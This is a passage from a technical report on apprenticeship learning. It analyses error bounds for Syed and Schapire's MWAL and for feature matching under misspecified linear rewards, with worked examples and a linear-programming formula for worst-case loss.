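For the version of MWAL that runs without an expert, Syed and Schapire again subtract 2ε_R/(1−γ), but half of that seems to be enough, because the guarantee concerns the value of only one policy and so requires only one application of the lemma. The published number of rounds appears to be too small. MWAL rescales payoffs from a range of width 4/(1−γ) to a range of width 1, and undoing this should multiply the multiplicative-weights error by 4/(1−γ), but Syed's proof multiplies it by 1/(1−γ). If that is a mistake, the theorem requires 16 times as many rounds, though the number of trajectories and the ε_R term stay the same.

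Syed and Schapire also sketch the case where the learner must estimate the transition probabilities from the demonstrations. This adds only O(ε) to the loss, but the number of trajectories needed grows with the cube of the number of states, so the method loses its main advantage.

### A worked case

With γ = 0.99, ten features, δ = 0.05, a representation error ε_R of 0.01, and no error in planning, feature estimation or truncation, the error term is 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2. For a target loss of 5, ε′ is then (5 − 2)/3 = 1, and the theorem requires about 103,600 rounds and 119,800 trajectories. If ε_R were 0, it would require about 37,300 rounds and 43,100 trajectories. The following figures apply Syed and Schapire's formulas, as printed, to several targets.

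| Target loss | Rounds, ε_R = 0.01 | Trajectories, ε_R = 0.01 | Rounds, ε_R = 0 | Trajectories, ε_R = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14,600 | 16,900 | 9,300 | 10,800 |
| 5 | 103,600 | 119,800 | 37,300 | 43,100 |
| 3 | 932,500 | 1,078,500 | 103,600 | 119,800 |
| 2.1 | 93 million | 108 million | 211,500 | 244,500 |
| 2 | none suffices | none suffices | 233,100 | 269,600 |

No amount of data can lower the guaranteed loss to 2. The learner may do better than its guarantee, and whether it can actually do this badly is a separate question.

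In practice the designer does not know ε_R, so they cannot tell which row of the table applies. MWAL does not take ε_R as an input, and the designer cannot learn it from the demonstrations or the run. Once the designer fixes T and m, the guaranteed loss is 3ε′ + 2ε_R/(1−γ), with the second term unknown. If ε_R were 0.025 instead of 0.01, the target of 5 would be out of reach with any number of trajectories, but the designer would see the same output.

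The error term, 2ε_R/(1−γ), grows with the horizon, but so does the largest possible value, which is 1/(1−γ) when rewards can be as large as 1. The term is therefore always a share 2ε_R of that maximum. With ε_R = 0.01, it is 0.2 out of 10 for γ = 0.9, 2 out of 100 for γ = 0.99 and 20 out of 1,000 for γ = 0.999, which is 2% each time. "Graceful degradation" is a fair description of the error as a share of the largest possible value.

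However, comparing the error term with the largest possible value is often misleading. Suppose that a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 when it hands over a parcel and nothing before or after. No policy has a value above 1, however long the horizon. With γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0.01, the error term is 2, which exceeds the difference in value between the best policy and never moving, so even a robot that never moves satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee can rule out that robot only if ε_R is below 0.005. Tasks with rare rewards therefore need much more accurate features than tasks with a reward at every step, even when the individual rewards are the same size.

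### Why the number of features does not multiply the error

The error term 2ε_R/(1−γ) does not depend on the number of features k. For a fixed γ and ε_R = 0.01, it is the same with two features as with a thousand.

In each round, MWAL constructs a reward w·φ and plans for it. This reward is exactly linear in the features, so the planning step involves no misspecification. MWAL also never observes rewards, so it cannot fit weights to them. The residual therefore enters the analysis only when the analyst compares the final policy with the expert under the true reward. Syed notes that his analysis carries over to the projection algorithm with minor changes, and the six-line derivation above shows the same thing directly.

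Slightly wrong linear features can do much more harm in reinforcement learning, where the learner has no expert and must discover by trial which actions earn reward. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) studies features whose weighted sums approximate the action values of every policy. An action value is the expected total reward from taking an action and following the policy afterwards. The paper proves that with an approximation error of order √(H/k), where H is the number of steps in the task, the learner may still need a number of trials exponential in H. This holds even if the learner knows all the transition probabilities, so the unknown reward alone is enough to make the problem hard. An apprenticeship learner also knows the transitions but not the reward, so why it avoids this difficulty is less obvious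 than it may seem.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, reduced the difficulty to a single choice among n actions, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. If the number of features k is at least 8 ln n/η², there are n feature vectors of length 1 that are almost perpendicular, with inner products of at most η in absolute value. If the weights equal the feature vector of the rewarded action, the weighted sum is exactly 1 for that action and within η of 0 for the rest, so the features represent the reward to within η. The same is true whichever action is rewarded, so the features don't indicate which one it is, and the learner has to try (n+1)/2 actions on average. For a million actions and η = 0.1, about 11,000 features are enough, and the learner needs about 500,000 trials.

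An extension that is not in the paper adds an expert who takes the rewarded action. The expert's feature expectations are that action's feature vector. A learner that takes the same action with probability p, and other actions the rest of the time, has feature expectations at least (1−p)(1−η) away from the expert's. If the learner matches them to within 0.01 and η = 0.1, then p is at least 0.988, so one demonstration replaces half a million trials. Du, Kakade and colleagues state in general terms that their lower bounds imply an exponential gap between reinforcement learning and imitation learning, and this is a small instance of it.

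Learners without an expert can avoid needing exponentially many trials if they accept a larger loss. Lattimore and colleagues showed that a learner with k features and an error of η can always find an action within 2η(1 + √(2k)) of the best after about 4k ln ln k + 16 trials. They also showed that, for some feature maps, getting much closer than η√k takes exponentially many trials. (The literature calls this the ε√d amplification, writing ε for η and d for k.) With k = 1,000 and η = 0.01, the learner gets within 0.92 of the best action in fewer than 8,000 trials, which is of little use if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Getting within 0.02 can take more than 10¹³ trials. In a one-step task, where γ is 0, the error term for feature matching is 2ε_R, which is 0.02 when ε_R is also 0.01.

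The factor √k comes from extrapolation. The learner tries a well-chosen set of actions, fits weights to their rewards by least squares and uses the weights to predict the rewards of untried actions. Each observed reward may be off the linear model by η, which distorts the fitted weights. Even with the best choice of actions to try, this distortion can shift the predicted reward of some untried action by up to about η√(2k), and the learner is liable to pick an action whose reward it overestimates. Lattimore and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised learning has no such factor, because the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases and only the average error counts.

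Lattimore and colleagues obtained a loss of order η√k/(1−γ)² for tasks with many steps, and they believe that the horizon factor cannot be improved. With γ = 0.99 that factor is 10,000, compared with 200 for feature matching. The two bounds are not quite comparable, because η is the error in the action values of all policies and ε_R is the error in the reward. Lattimore and colleagues also bound the distance from the best possible policy, whereas feature matching bounds the distance from the expert, who may be mediocre.

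In *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, Van Roy and Dong (2019) concluded from the bandit example that a small approximation error isn't in itself evidence that the features are informative. With enough features, even uninformative ones approximate the reward well, so a low error is meaningful for a reinforcement learner only when k is small enough that η√k is small too. For an apprenticeship learner, a low ε_R is equally useful however the designer achieved it, because the expert provides the information about what to do. The only drawback of a long feature list is that it requires more demonstrations.

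Reinforcement learning can avoid the factor √k when few features matter. In *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, Du, Yang and Wang (2024) assumed that the best policy's action values depend, up to an error η, on a small fixed number of the features. Their algorithm loses at most 2ηH plus statistical error, which has the same form as 2ε_R/(1−γ) with H steps in place of the discounted horizon. They also proved that no algorithm with a reasonable number of samples can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, so a loss proportional to the horizon remains even in this favourable case.

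Recent work on reinforcement learning has a similar additive term. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) bounds the total loss over K episodes with an expression that includes a term proportional to K times the approximation error, which it describes as unavoidable in general. As with MWAL, this term adds a constant per episode that more experience does not reduce.

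The term can vanish, depending on where the errors lie. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) considers problems in which the total approximation error along a policy's path is at most a fixed fraction of that policy's shortfall from the best one. Good policies then meet almost no error, even if the model is badly wrong elsewhere, and the resulting bound has no additive term. Similarly, under the occupancy-distance bound for apprenticeship learning, a reward model that is badly wrong about driving into a river adds nothing to the loss if neither the expert nor the learner ever goes near one.

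## Policies that match the expert's features and still lose almost everything

With γ = 0.99 and a representation error of 0.01, the upper bound on the loss is at least 2, however much data the learner has. The actual loss can come close to this bound. In a process with only three states, a learner can match the expert's features perfectly and still lose 1.98.

### The fork

The agent starts in a state with reward 0 and chooses between two branches. One leads to a state with reward c and the other to a state with reward −c. Both of these states are absorbing, meaning the agent can never leave them. The designer has a single feature, which equals 1 in every state.

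The total of this feature is 1/(1−γ) whatever the agent does, so every policy matches every other policy. An expert on the good branch collects c from the second step onwards and has value γc/(1−γ). A learner on the bad branch has value −γc/(1−γ). The policy loss is therefore

2γc/(1−γ).

The best weight for the feature is 0, since any other weight increases the error in one of the absorbing states. ε_R is therefore c, and the error term is 2c/(1−γ). With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is 1.98 and the error term is 2.

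The factor γ in the loss, which comes from the shared first step, disappears if rewards can depend on actions. Suppose a process has one state, two actions with rewards c and −c, and again a constant feature. An expert who always takes the first action and a learner who always takes the second differ in value by 2c/(1−γ). Any smaller bound that depends only on ε_R and γ fails for this process, so improving on 2ε_R/(1−γ) requires more information about the process, the policies or the residual.

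MWAL can also fail on the fork. If the constant feature is 0 instead of 1, ε_R is also c under Syed and Schapire's limit on the weights. MWAL then plans for a reward of zero everywhere in every round, so all policies are optimal for that reward, and the theorem allows the planner to choose the bad branch each time.

The loss from a missing feature can be arbitrarily large only if γ can approach 1 or the range of rewards can grow without limit. With c = 1, the loss in the fork is 18 for γ = 0.9, 198 for γ = 0.99 and 1,998 for γ = 0.999, and it also grows without limit as c does. If γ and the range of rewards are both fixed, the values of two policies can differ by at most the highest reward minus the lowest, times 1/(1−γ). The loss can also be measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, which doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. By this measure, the learner on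 the bad branch loses the whole gap for every γ and every c.

Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ROIL*, use the same three-state process, with rewards of 1 and −1, to show a different failure. Their only feature is the true reward itself, but the demonstrations cover only what to do after reaching the good state. Their algorithm minimises its worst-case regret over all experts consistent with the data, so it takes each branch with probability ½ and gets value 0. They point out that a method that matches visiting frequencies may do well here, because every record in the data comes from the good state. With a constant feature, such a method loses that advantage, and more demonstrations do not help because any number of them produces the same feature expectations. The trajectories show which branch the expert took, but averaging the features discards that information.

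Choosing a branch by coin toss would halve the worst-case loss in the fork too. But feature matching gives the learner no reason to do this, because a coin toss matches the expert's features no better than either branch does.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a less extreme version of the fork. It proves that a learner with a small average mismatch per step can fall behind the expert by an amount proportional to the length of the task, even when the class of rewards contains the true one. In the paper's example, the expert never takes a certain action, but the learner takes it at the start with probability ε, falls off a cliff and stays at the bottom. The learner then loses 1 for the action and 1 for every later step, so the expected loss over T steps is εT. In this setting the learner can at least detect the problem, because time at the bottom counts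 towards the mismatch.

In a variation not in the paper, the designer includes a feature for the action but none for the bottom of the cliff. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of falling, the learner's feature expectations differ from the expert's by 0.01, and the loss is 1. A designer who set the matching tolerance at 0.01 would accept this learner. With a feature for the bottom, the mismatch would be about 0.99.

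### Five cells and one visible feature

The fork may seem unfair, because no designer would choose a constant feature. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018), which studies learners that see only some of the features on which the reward depends, gives a more natural example. Five cells lie in a row, with rewards −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at each step. From an end cell it can only move inwards. The learner's single feature is 1 in the middle cell and 0 elsewhere.

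The optimal policy goes right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. Its mirror image goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2. Both spend the same discounted time in the middle cell, because each visits it only when starting there or crossing from the opposite side. Haug and colleagues note that no other deterministic policy matches the optimal one. They rank the policies but give no values, so the figures below are calculated from the listed rewards with γ = 0.9.

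Starting from cells 1 to 5, the optimal policy has values of 3.92, 5.47, 6.63, 7.37 and 7.63, which average 6.20. Its mirror image has a value of −6.20, and by symmetry no policy does worse. A learner can therefore match the expert's features exactly and still end up with the worst possible policy.

The loss is 12.4. The weight on the middle cell cannot change the errors of 1 in the end cells, so ε_R = 1 and the worst-case bound is 20. Counting only the 8.3 units of time that the two policies spend differently lowers the bound to 16.6. Comparing times by cell is enough because the reward does not depend on the action. The bound still exceeds the loss because it applies the full error of 1 to all of the time spent differently, although about half of that time is in cells 2 and 4, where the error is only 0.5.

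Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm can return the mirror image, because it may start with any policy. If it starts with "always go left", the features already match, so it stops at once and returns the worst possible policy. Other starting points lose less. Suppose it starts with a policy that hovers between cells 3 and 4. This policy spends too much time in the middle, so the algorithm next plans to avoid the middle cell, then mixes the two policies to match the expert's total exactly. An agent that starts in the middle cell can avoid it equally well by going left or right. If the planner chooses right, the mixed policy has value 1.39, and if it chooses left, −1.06. The loss is then 4.8 or 7.3, which is less than 12.4 but still large relative to the expert's value of 6.20.

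### Why a worse demonstration can be safer

Haug and colleagues conclude from the corridor that a teacher who knows what the learner can see may do better to demonstrate a policy that isn't optimal. They suggest going to the middle and then alternating between cells 3 and 4. The only other deterministic policy that matches this one's features alternates between cells 2 and 3. It is worse than the demonstration, but much better than alternating between cells 1 and 2.

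This learner gets only one number from a demonstration, the discounted time spent in the middle cell, and may choose any policy with the same total. The optimal policy's total is 0.54, which leaves over nine units of time that the learner can spend anywhere else, including at the bad end. The suggested demonstration's total is 4.65, the most any policy can achieve. To match it, the learner must take the shortest route to the middle and return there every second step, so it can choose only which side to step out to.

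The same reasoning points to an even safer demonstration, though it is not in the paper. At the other extreme, an agent can avoid the middle cell unless it starts there, for a total of 0.20. A learner that matches this total must stay on the side where it starts, so it has a choice only when it starts in the middle cell. Its poor results from cells 1 and 2 cancel its good results from cells 4 and 5.

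| Demonstrated policy | Its value | Discounted time in the middle | Lowest value of a learner that matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right, then alternate between cells 4 and 5 | 6.20 | 0.54 | −6.20 |
| Go to the middle, then alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 2.09 | 4.65 | −2.09 |
| Stay on the starting side (from the middle, go right) | 1.33 | 0.20 | −1.33 |

The last column covers both randomised and deterministic policies. Mixing two policies averages both their values and their times in the middle, so the lowest value for a given time is a convex function of that time. A convex function is highest at one end of its range, so no demonstration can guarantee a value above −1.33.

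The safer demonstrations also rule out the 6.20 that a learner gets if it happens to match the optimal demonstration in the right way. If the learner is equally likely to end up with the demonstrated policy or its mirror image, its average value is 0 in every row. Choosing a different demonstration therefore narrows the range of outcomes in this corridor without improving the average. A teacher who can address the missing features would presumably prefer to do that.

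A related effect appears when the reward is linear in the features but the learner cannot match the expert's feature values. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) consider a learner with its own constraints. In their gridworld, each "star" is worth 1 and each "plus" 0.9, and the learner avoids certain coloured cells. The optimal policy goes to the nearest star and stays there. If the learner's constraints rule this out, it picks the allowed policy whose features are closest to the demonstration, regardless of that policy's value.

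As an invented example, suppose the teacher demonstrates 10 stars and no pluses, while the learner can collect at most 4 stars, or 8 pluses, or a mixture. The closest the learner can get to (10, 0) is (4, 0), which is worth 4. If the teacher had demonstrated 8 pluses instead, the learner would have matched them and earned 7.2. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that a teacher who knows the learner's constraints never does worse than one who demonstrates the optimal policy, provided that the teacher can convey feature expectations exactly. The proof is short because the informed teacher can choose the best policy among those the learner can match.

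### The exact worst-case loss

In the corridor, symmetry made the worst learner easy to find. In general, finding it is a linear program, whose dual gives an exact formula for the loss. The derivation below uses only standard tools, but it was done for this report and is not a published theorem.

The unknown is the learner's occupancy measure d(s,a). Its entries must be nonnegative, and the time spent in each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from other states and from itself. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, call these the Bellman flow constraints. Any d that satisfies them belongs to some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability d(s,a) divided by the total time in s. So the worst learner with perfectly matching features solves this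 problem:

minimise Σ d(s,a) R*(s,a), subject to d ≥ 0, the flow constraints, and Σ d(s,a) φ(s,a) = μ_E.

Every linear program has a dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the flow constraints contribute a number h(s) for each state, and the matching constraints contribute a weight for each feature. The numbers h(s) turn out to be shaping potentials. For any w and h, let

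r(s,a) = R*(s,a) − w·φ(s,a) − h(s) + γE[h(s′)],

which is the residual with a shaping term taken out. The worst-case loss is then

**min over w and h of Σ d_E(s,a) r(s,a), subject to r(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.**

The designer looks for a weighted sum of features, plus shaping, that never exceeds the true reward. The loss is the smallest total gap between the true reward and such a sum along the expert's path.

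That no matching learner can lose more than this takes three lines to prove.

1. V(π_E) − V(π) = Σ (d_E − d) R*, by the definition of value.
2. = Σ (d_E − d) r, because the features match and the shaping term adds the same amount to every policy's value.
3. ≤ Σ d_E r, because d and r are both nonnegative.

Strong duality for linear programs proves the other direction, that some learner that matches the expert's features has a loss equal to the minimum. Strong duality applies because the expert's own occupancy measure satisfies all the constraints and the values are bounded. The weights need no limit because, when the features match perfectly, even huge weights add nothing to the loss.

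There is a simpler way to read the formula. For fixed weights, the best h(s) is the lowest residual total that any policy can get from state s onwards. Substituting this gives

worst-case loss = min over w of [ the expert's residual total − the lowest residual total of any policy ].

This quantity is like the gap between the highest and lowest residual totals, which is one way to measure a residual, except that it uses the expert's total instead of the highest. It is also the expert's regret under the reward w·φ − R*, which is how far the expert falls short of the best policy for that reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) calls this shortfall the suboptimality gap and notes that it is zero exactly when the occupancy measure maximises the reward.

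In the corridor with the optimal expert, the best weight is 0, and r is an action's advantage over the worst available action. Only the expert's moves in cells 2, 3 and 4 contribute, because there is no choice of action in the end cells.

| Cell | Expert's discounted time | r for the expert's action | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 1.71 | 0.93 |
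| 4 | 4.57 | 2.44 | 11.14 |
| 5 | 4.31 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 12.41, which is the loss to the mirror image. A weight of 0 means matching the feature did not help at all, and a learner that ignored the demonstrations could not have done worse. When the demonstration instead alternates between cells 3 and 4, a weight of 0 gives 8.30, the demonstrator's lead over the worst policy, but the true worst case is 4.19, from a weight of 1 on the middle cell.

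Related duals appear in other papers. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) describes inverse reinforcement learning as the dual of matching the expert's occupancy measure, with the recovered cost function as the dual's solution. The dual most similar to the formula for the worst-case loss is in Kamoutsi and colleagues. It also minimises a nonnegative quantity weighted by the expert's occupancy measure, over both weights and value functions, but it contains no fixed true reward. It finds the allowed cost function under which the expert is closest to optimal, and if the expert is optimal for the true cost, its solutions are exactly the allowed costs that make the expert optimal. The formula for the worst-case loss applies the same minimisation to w·φ − R* instead of w·φ.

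### Back to the standard bound

The error term 2ε_R/(1−γ) comes from one choice of weights and shaping term in the formula. With the weights that achieve ε_R, the residual lies between −ε_R and ε_R everywhere. Adding the constant ε_R, which is a shaping term with h = −ε_R/(1−γ) in every state, gives an r between 0 and 2ε_R. The expert's discounted time adds up to 1/(1−γ), so r totals at most 2ε_R/(1−γ) over that time.

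This choice is usually not the best. In the fork it gives r = 2c in the good state and r = c at the start, for a total of c + 2γc/(1−γ). Raising the start state's potential by c removes the first term and leaves 2γc/(1−γ), which is exactly the loss. In other processes the potentials can reduce the total much more, because they can reflect where the agent can go, whereas ε_R is calculated as if the agent could reach any state immediately and stay there.

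The formula also extends to imperfect matching. If the learner's feature expectations may differ from the expert's by a distance of up to ε, the exact worst-case loss is

min over w and h of [ Σ d_E(s,a) r(s,a) + ‖w‖₂ · ε ], again with r ≥ 0.

Large weights now carry a penalty, as they did in the comparison of large weights with large residuals. In the corridor with the optimal expert, the weight is 0 and the tolerance makes no difference, since the learner can already do as badly as possible.

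A designer who doesn't know R* can't evaluate the formula, but can try it on guesses. The designer can list things that the expert might care about and the features omit, add each one to a plausible reward, and compute how much a matching learner could lose. For a process the size of Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, this means solving a linear program with about 16,400 variables and 65,500 constraints, which ordinary solvers can easily handle. It also requires an estimate of the expert's residual total, which is the average of one more feature over the same demonstrations.

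### When a missing feature costs nothing

The worst-case loss is never negative, because the expert's own policy is among those that match the expert's features. It is zero exactly when there are weights for which no policy has a lower residual total than the expert. This can happen even if the reward is far outside the span of the features.

A learner that matches the expert's features does no worse than the expert on the residual, the part of the true reward those features omit, if the residual consists only of shaping terms or if the expert does as badly as possible on it. For example, if a driver with no interest in fuel economy burns as much fuel as the car can burn, a learner whose features omit fuel consumption will do no worse on it.

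More usefully, the expert's features may leave the learner no freedom. The toy-car driver's reward of −0.2 in the left lane is missing from the features. If the car can be in any lane at any time, and the expert again spends 6 units of time in the right lane, 3 in the middle and 1 in the left, the worst learner that matches the expert's features moves all 3 middle units to the left lane and loses 0.6. With weights of 0.6 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.2, r is 0.2 in the middle lane and 0 everywhere else, so the formula gives the same loss, 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

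If the same driver stays in the right lane for all 10 units, the loss is 0, because a learner that matches this total has no time left for any other lane. The reward and ε_R = 0.2 are unchanged, so the error term is still 4. The loss would also be 0 under any other reward. Whenever the expert's policy is uniquely optimal for some weighted sum of the features, a learner that matches the features perfectly must have the same occupancy measure as the expert. A designer can check this condition without knowing R*. The protection is weaker when matching is imperfect, because the weights needed to show that the loss is small may have to be large.

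A designer may not be able to tell from the demonstrations that a feature is missing. Haug and colleagues prove that if part of the true reward lies in directions the learner cannot observe, an optimal expert looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. But the proof assumes that the set of attainable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a finite process this set is a polytope, and a policy at one of its corners can be optimal for many different rewards.

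The test works in the corridor, where the optimal policy spends neither the most nor the least possible time in the middle cell, so no nonzero weight makes it optimal. It gives no warning about the driver who stays in the right lane, because that driver looks optimal to a learner that rewards only time in that lane, but this case is harmless. It also gives no warning in the fork, where every reward the learner can express is constant, so both the expert and the learner on the bad branch look optimal.

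## When an algorithm tries to beat the expert under a wrong reward class

MWAL, Syed and Schapire's algorithm, assumes that more of each feature is never worse, and looks for a policy whose totals exceed the expert's on every feature. Such a policy must behave differently from the expert, because the same behavior would produce the same totals. A learner that only matches the expert's totals may also behave very differently, but it doesn't have to.

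For any allowed weights w with residual e, the learner's true advantage over the expert has two parts:

V(ψ) − V(π_E) = w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E) + Σ (d_ψ − d_E) e.

MWAL works only on the first part, which it raises to at least the game value v*, apart from small errors. The second part is the residual on the time that the two policies spend differently, and the algorithm does not limit it. The learner can raise a feature's total above the expert's only by spending its time differently. If the feature varies over a range of width b, each unit of discounted time moved adds at most b, so an advantage of v* requires moving at least v*/b units (a bound calculated here). A larger guaranteed improvement therefore requires a larger minimum departure from the expert's behaviour.

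### A car with two speeds

In an invented example, a car has one state and two actions, driving slowly and driving fast, with γ = 0.9. The only feature is speed, which is 0.5 for slow and 1 for fast. The road has a danger that this feature does not capture, so the true reward is 0.5 for slow and −1 for fast. The expert knows about the danger and drives slowly.

| Policy | Discounted total of the speed feature | True value |
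|---|---|---|
| Expert (always slow) | 5 | 5 |
| Learner that matches exactly (always slow) | 5 | 5 |
| MWAL (always fast) | 10 | −10 |

With a single feature the weight must be 1, so the game value is 10 − 5 = 5. MWAL plans for speed in every round and drives fast. The first part of its advantage is 5, but the residual is −2 for every unit of fast driving, so the second part is −20 and the learner does 15 worse than the expert.

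This does not contradict Syed and Schapire's theorem. The representation error ε_R is 2, so the error term is 40 and the guaranteed value is 5 + 5 − 40 = −30, even with no other errors. The true value of −10 is the lowest that any policy can have here, so every policy satisfies the guarantee.

Exact matching loses nothing, because 5 is the lowest possible total and only a car that always drives slowly has it. A learner that drives fast a fraction p of the time misses the expert's total by 5p and loses 15p, three times the mismatch. The factor is 3 because the true reward equals 2 − 3φ. The constant doesn't affect comparisons between policies, so the reward is effectively a weighted sum of the features, with a weight of −3. A danger that rises with speed therefore has the same effect as a wrong sign, which is a problem for MWAL because it depends on having the right sign, but not for matching,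 which works with either.

One feature is a degenerate case. Syed notes that with k = 1 the problem reduces to ordinary planning for a known reward, so the expert hardly matters. But the same loss can occur with two features. Suppose the designer adds a second feature that is always 0. No policy can beat the expert on that feature, so the game value falls to 0. MWAL still gives speed a positive weight in every round, drives fast and ends up with −10, so a game value of 0 does not by itself prevent this loss.

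A positive game value can, however, serve as a warning. By the minmax theorem, v* is the smallest amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy, over all allowed rewards. If it is positive, either the expert is making mistakes or the true reward is outside the class. Demonstrations alone cannot distinguish the two, but a designer may have good reason to think that the expert is within η of optimal. In that case v* can be at most η + 2ε_R/(1−γ), and so

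ε_R ≥ (1−γ)(v* − η)/2.

For the optimal expert in the speed example, this gives ε_R ≥ 0.25. The true value is 2, so the bound is weak, but the designer can compute it without observing any rewards.

### The highway experiment

In Syed and Schapire's highway simulator, the collision feature is 0 during contact with another car and 0.5 otherwise, and the off-road feature is 0 on the grass and 0.5 otherwise. The speed feature is 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for the three available speeds. These definitions include the sign assumption, since a higher value of each feature is meant to be better.

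| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

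MWAL doesn't slow down to avoid its remaining collisions because, as Syed explains, the opponent could then put all the weight on speed, and the learner would score below the fast expert. The game value is 0 for the same reason, since no policy can exceed top speed. The theorem guarantees only that MWAL will do about as well as this expert, so the drop from 1.1 collisions to 0.5 was not guaranteed.

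In a second test in Syed's thesis, the whole improvement is a bonus of this kind. Each of three experts was optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two, which again makes the game value 0. Under randomly drawn nonnegative weights, the experts' average values were 8.25, 6.32 and 7.49, and MWAL's were 9.83, 8.76 and 9.74. A linear-programming algorithm with the same theoretical guarantee reached only 8.84, 7.26 and 8.12. Syed drew the true rewards from the assumed class, so the test shows how much the algorithms gain when the assumed signs are correct but doesn't measure how much they could lose when those signs are wrong.

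MWAL's policy from the bad expert has the same entries in the table as its policy with no expert, so the demonstrations apparently made no difference. A designer would want this result if the driver was incompetent or malicious.

The driver may also have had a different reward. A stunt driver on a closed set, for example, might be paid to hit cars at low speed. Syed calls the bad driving "essentially the worst possible policy" under any allowed weights, and the worst policy for a reward is the best policy for its negative. If all the signs are reversed, this driver is an excellent expert and MWAL has discarded everything the driver demonstrated. Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver was such a case.

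The trajectories are identical under both readings, so they cannot show which is correct. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) cites proofs that behaviour alone cannot identify the reward, whether or not the demonstrator is optimal. The highway experiment cannot show which reading is correct either, because it reports how the cars drove but not a true reward. The claim that MWAL's policy is better than the expert's depends on the signs the designer chose for the features.

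Brown and colleagues' own method, D-REX, replaces the assumption about signs with the assumption that adding random actions makes the demonstrator's behavior worse. It trains a copy of the demonstrator, adds more and more random actions to the copy, and learns a reward that ranks the more random versions lower. In the speed example, random actions would add fast driving, so D-REX should correctly learn that speed is bad. With the bad driver, random actions would presumably reduce collisions, so D-REX would learn that collisions are good. That reward suits the stunt driver but is disastrous if the driver was simply bad.

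### Adding the negative of each feature

When the signs of the reward weights are unknown, Syed and Schapire list each feature with its negative and add a feature that is always 0. This protects the learner by forcing the game value to 0. If the learner gains on a feature relative to the expert, it loses the same amount on that feature's negative, where the opponent can put all the weight. An optimal learner therefore matches the expert on every feature.

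The longer list does not raise ε_R above its value under Abbeel and Ng's limit, because a negative weight on a feature can be written as a positive weight on its negation, and any leftover weight can go on the zero feature. In the speed example, ε_R falls from 2 to 2/3, with an effective weight of −1/3 on speed. The guaranteed value rises from −30 to about −8.3, and the actual value from −10 to 5.

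The extra computation is modest because MWAL's number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 3 features to 7 adds 77% to the number of rounds, and going from 100 to 201 adds 15%. The learner needs no additional demonstrations, because negating the estimate of a feature's total gives an estimate of its negative's total.

Adding the negation of even one feature removes the whole guaranteed improvement, since the opponent can always choose that feature and its negation. The learner may still improve on the other features, as it did with the fast expert. On the highway, a designer who suspects that the bad driver had a good reason to go slowly but not to hit cars could negate only the speed feature. An optimal learner would then have to drive slowly but could stop crashing.

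In the extreme case, Syed describes a feature list that contains an indicator for every state and the negative of each indicator. Every reward is then in the class up to scale, so the learner has to mimic the expert throughout.

### Without an expert

With no demonstrations, MWAL looks for the policy with the highest value under the worst allowed weights:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of w·μ(ψ).

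With the same number of rounds as before, Syed and Schapire's corollary guarantees V(ψ) ≥ v* − ε, without the condition on the number of trajectories or the truncation error ε_H. In the speed example, v* is 10 and the printed bound is 10 − 40 = −30. Half the error term should be enough for a single policy, and it gives a bound of 10 − 20 = −10, which is exactly what the learner gets.

Syed and Schapire call the highway policy that MWAL learns without an expert the best policy for the worst-case reward, but at least one other policy is equally good by that measure. A car that avoids all collisions and stays on the road scores 0.5 on both features at every step, and even slow driving scores 0.5 on speed. A careful driver therefore has the same worst-case value at slow speed as at medium speed. The worst case depends on where the designer set the zero of each feature, a choice that cancels out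 when the learner compares itself with an expert.

Negated features don't help without an expert, for the same reason. With speed and its negative both on the list, the learner would keep its speed total as close to 0 as possible. In the example that happens to mean driving slowly, but if the designer had written slow as −1 and fast as −0.5, it would mean driving fast.

### When improving is worth the risk

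Matching can also lose reward, because it copies the expert's real faults. Suppose the road in the speed example is safe, the true reward equals the speed feature, and the expert drives slowly out of habit. MWAL earns 10 and a matching learner earns only 5. Compared with matching, MWAL gains 5 if the road is safe and loses 15 if it is dangerous, so matching is better on average when the probability of danger exceeds a quarter.

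The expert's behaviour is evidence about whether the road is dangerous. Suppose the designer initially thinks there is a 10% chance of danger, and expects all experts to drive slowly on a dangerous road and 20% of them to drive slowly on a safe one. After watching an expert drive slowly, the designer should raise the probability of danger to about 36%, which favours matching the expert. MWAL does not make this inference because no reward in its class includes the danger.

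Brown and colleagues give a condition under which a learner that optimises an estimated linear reward is certain to beat the demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy must exceed

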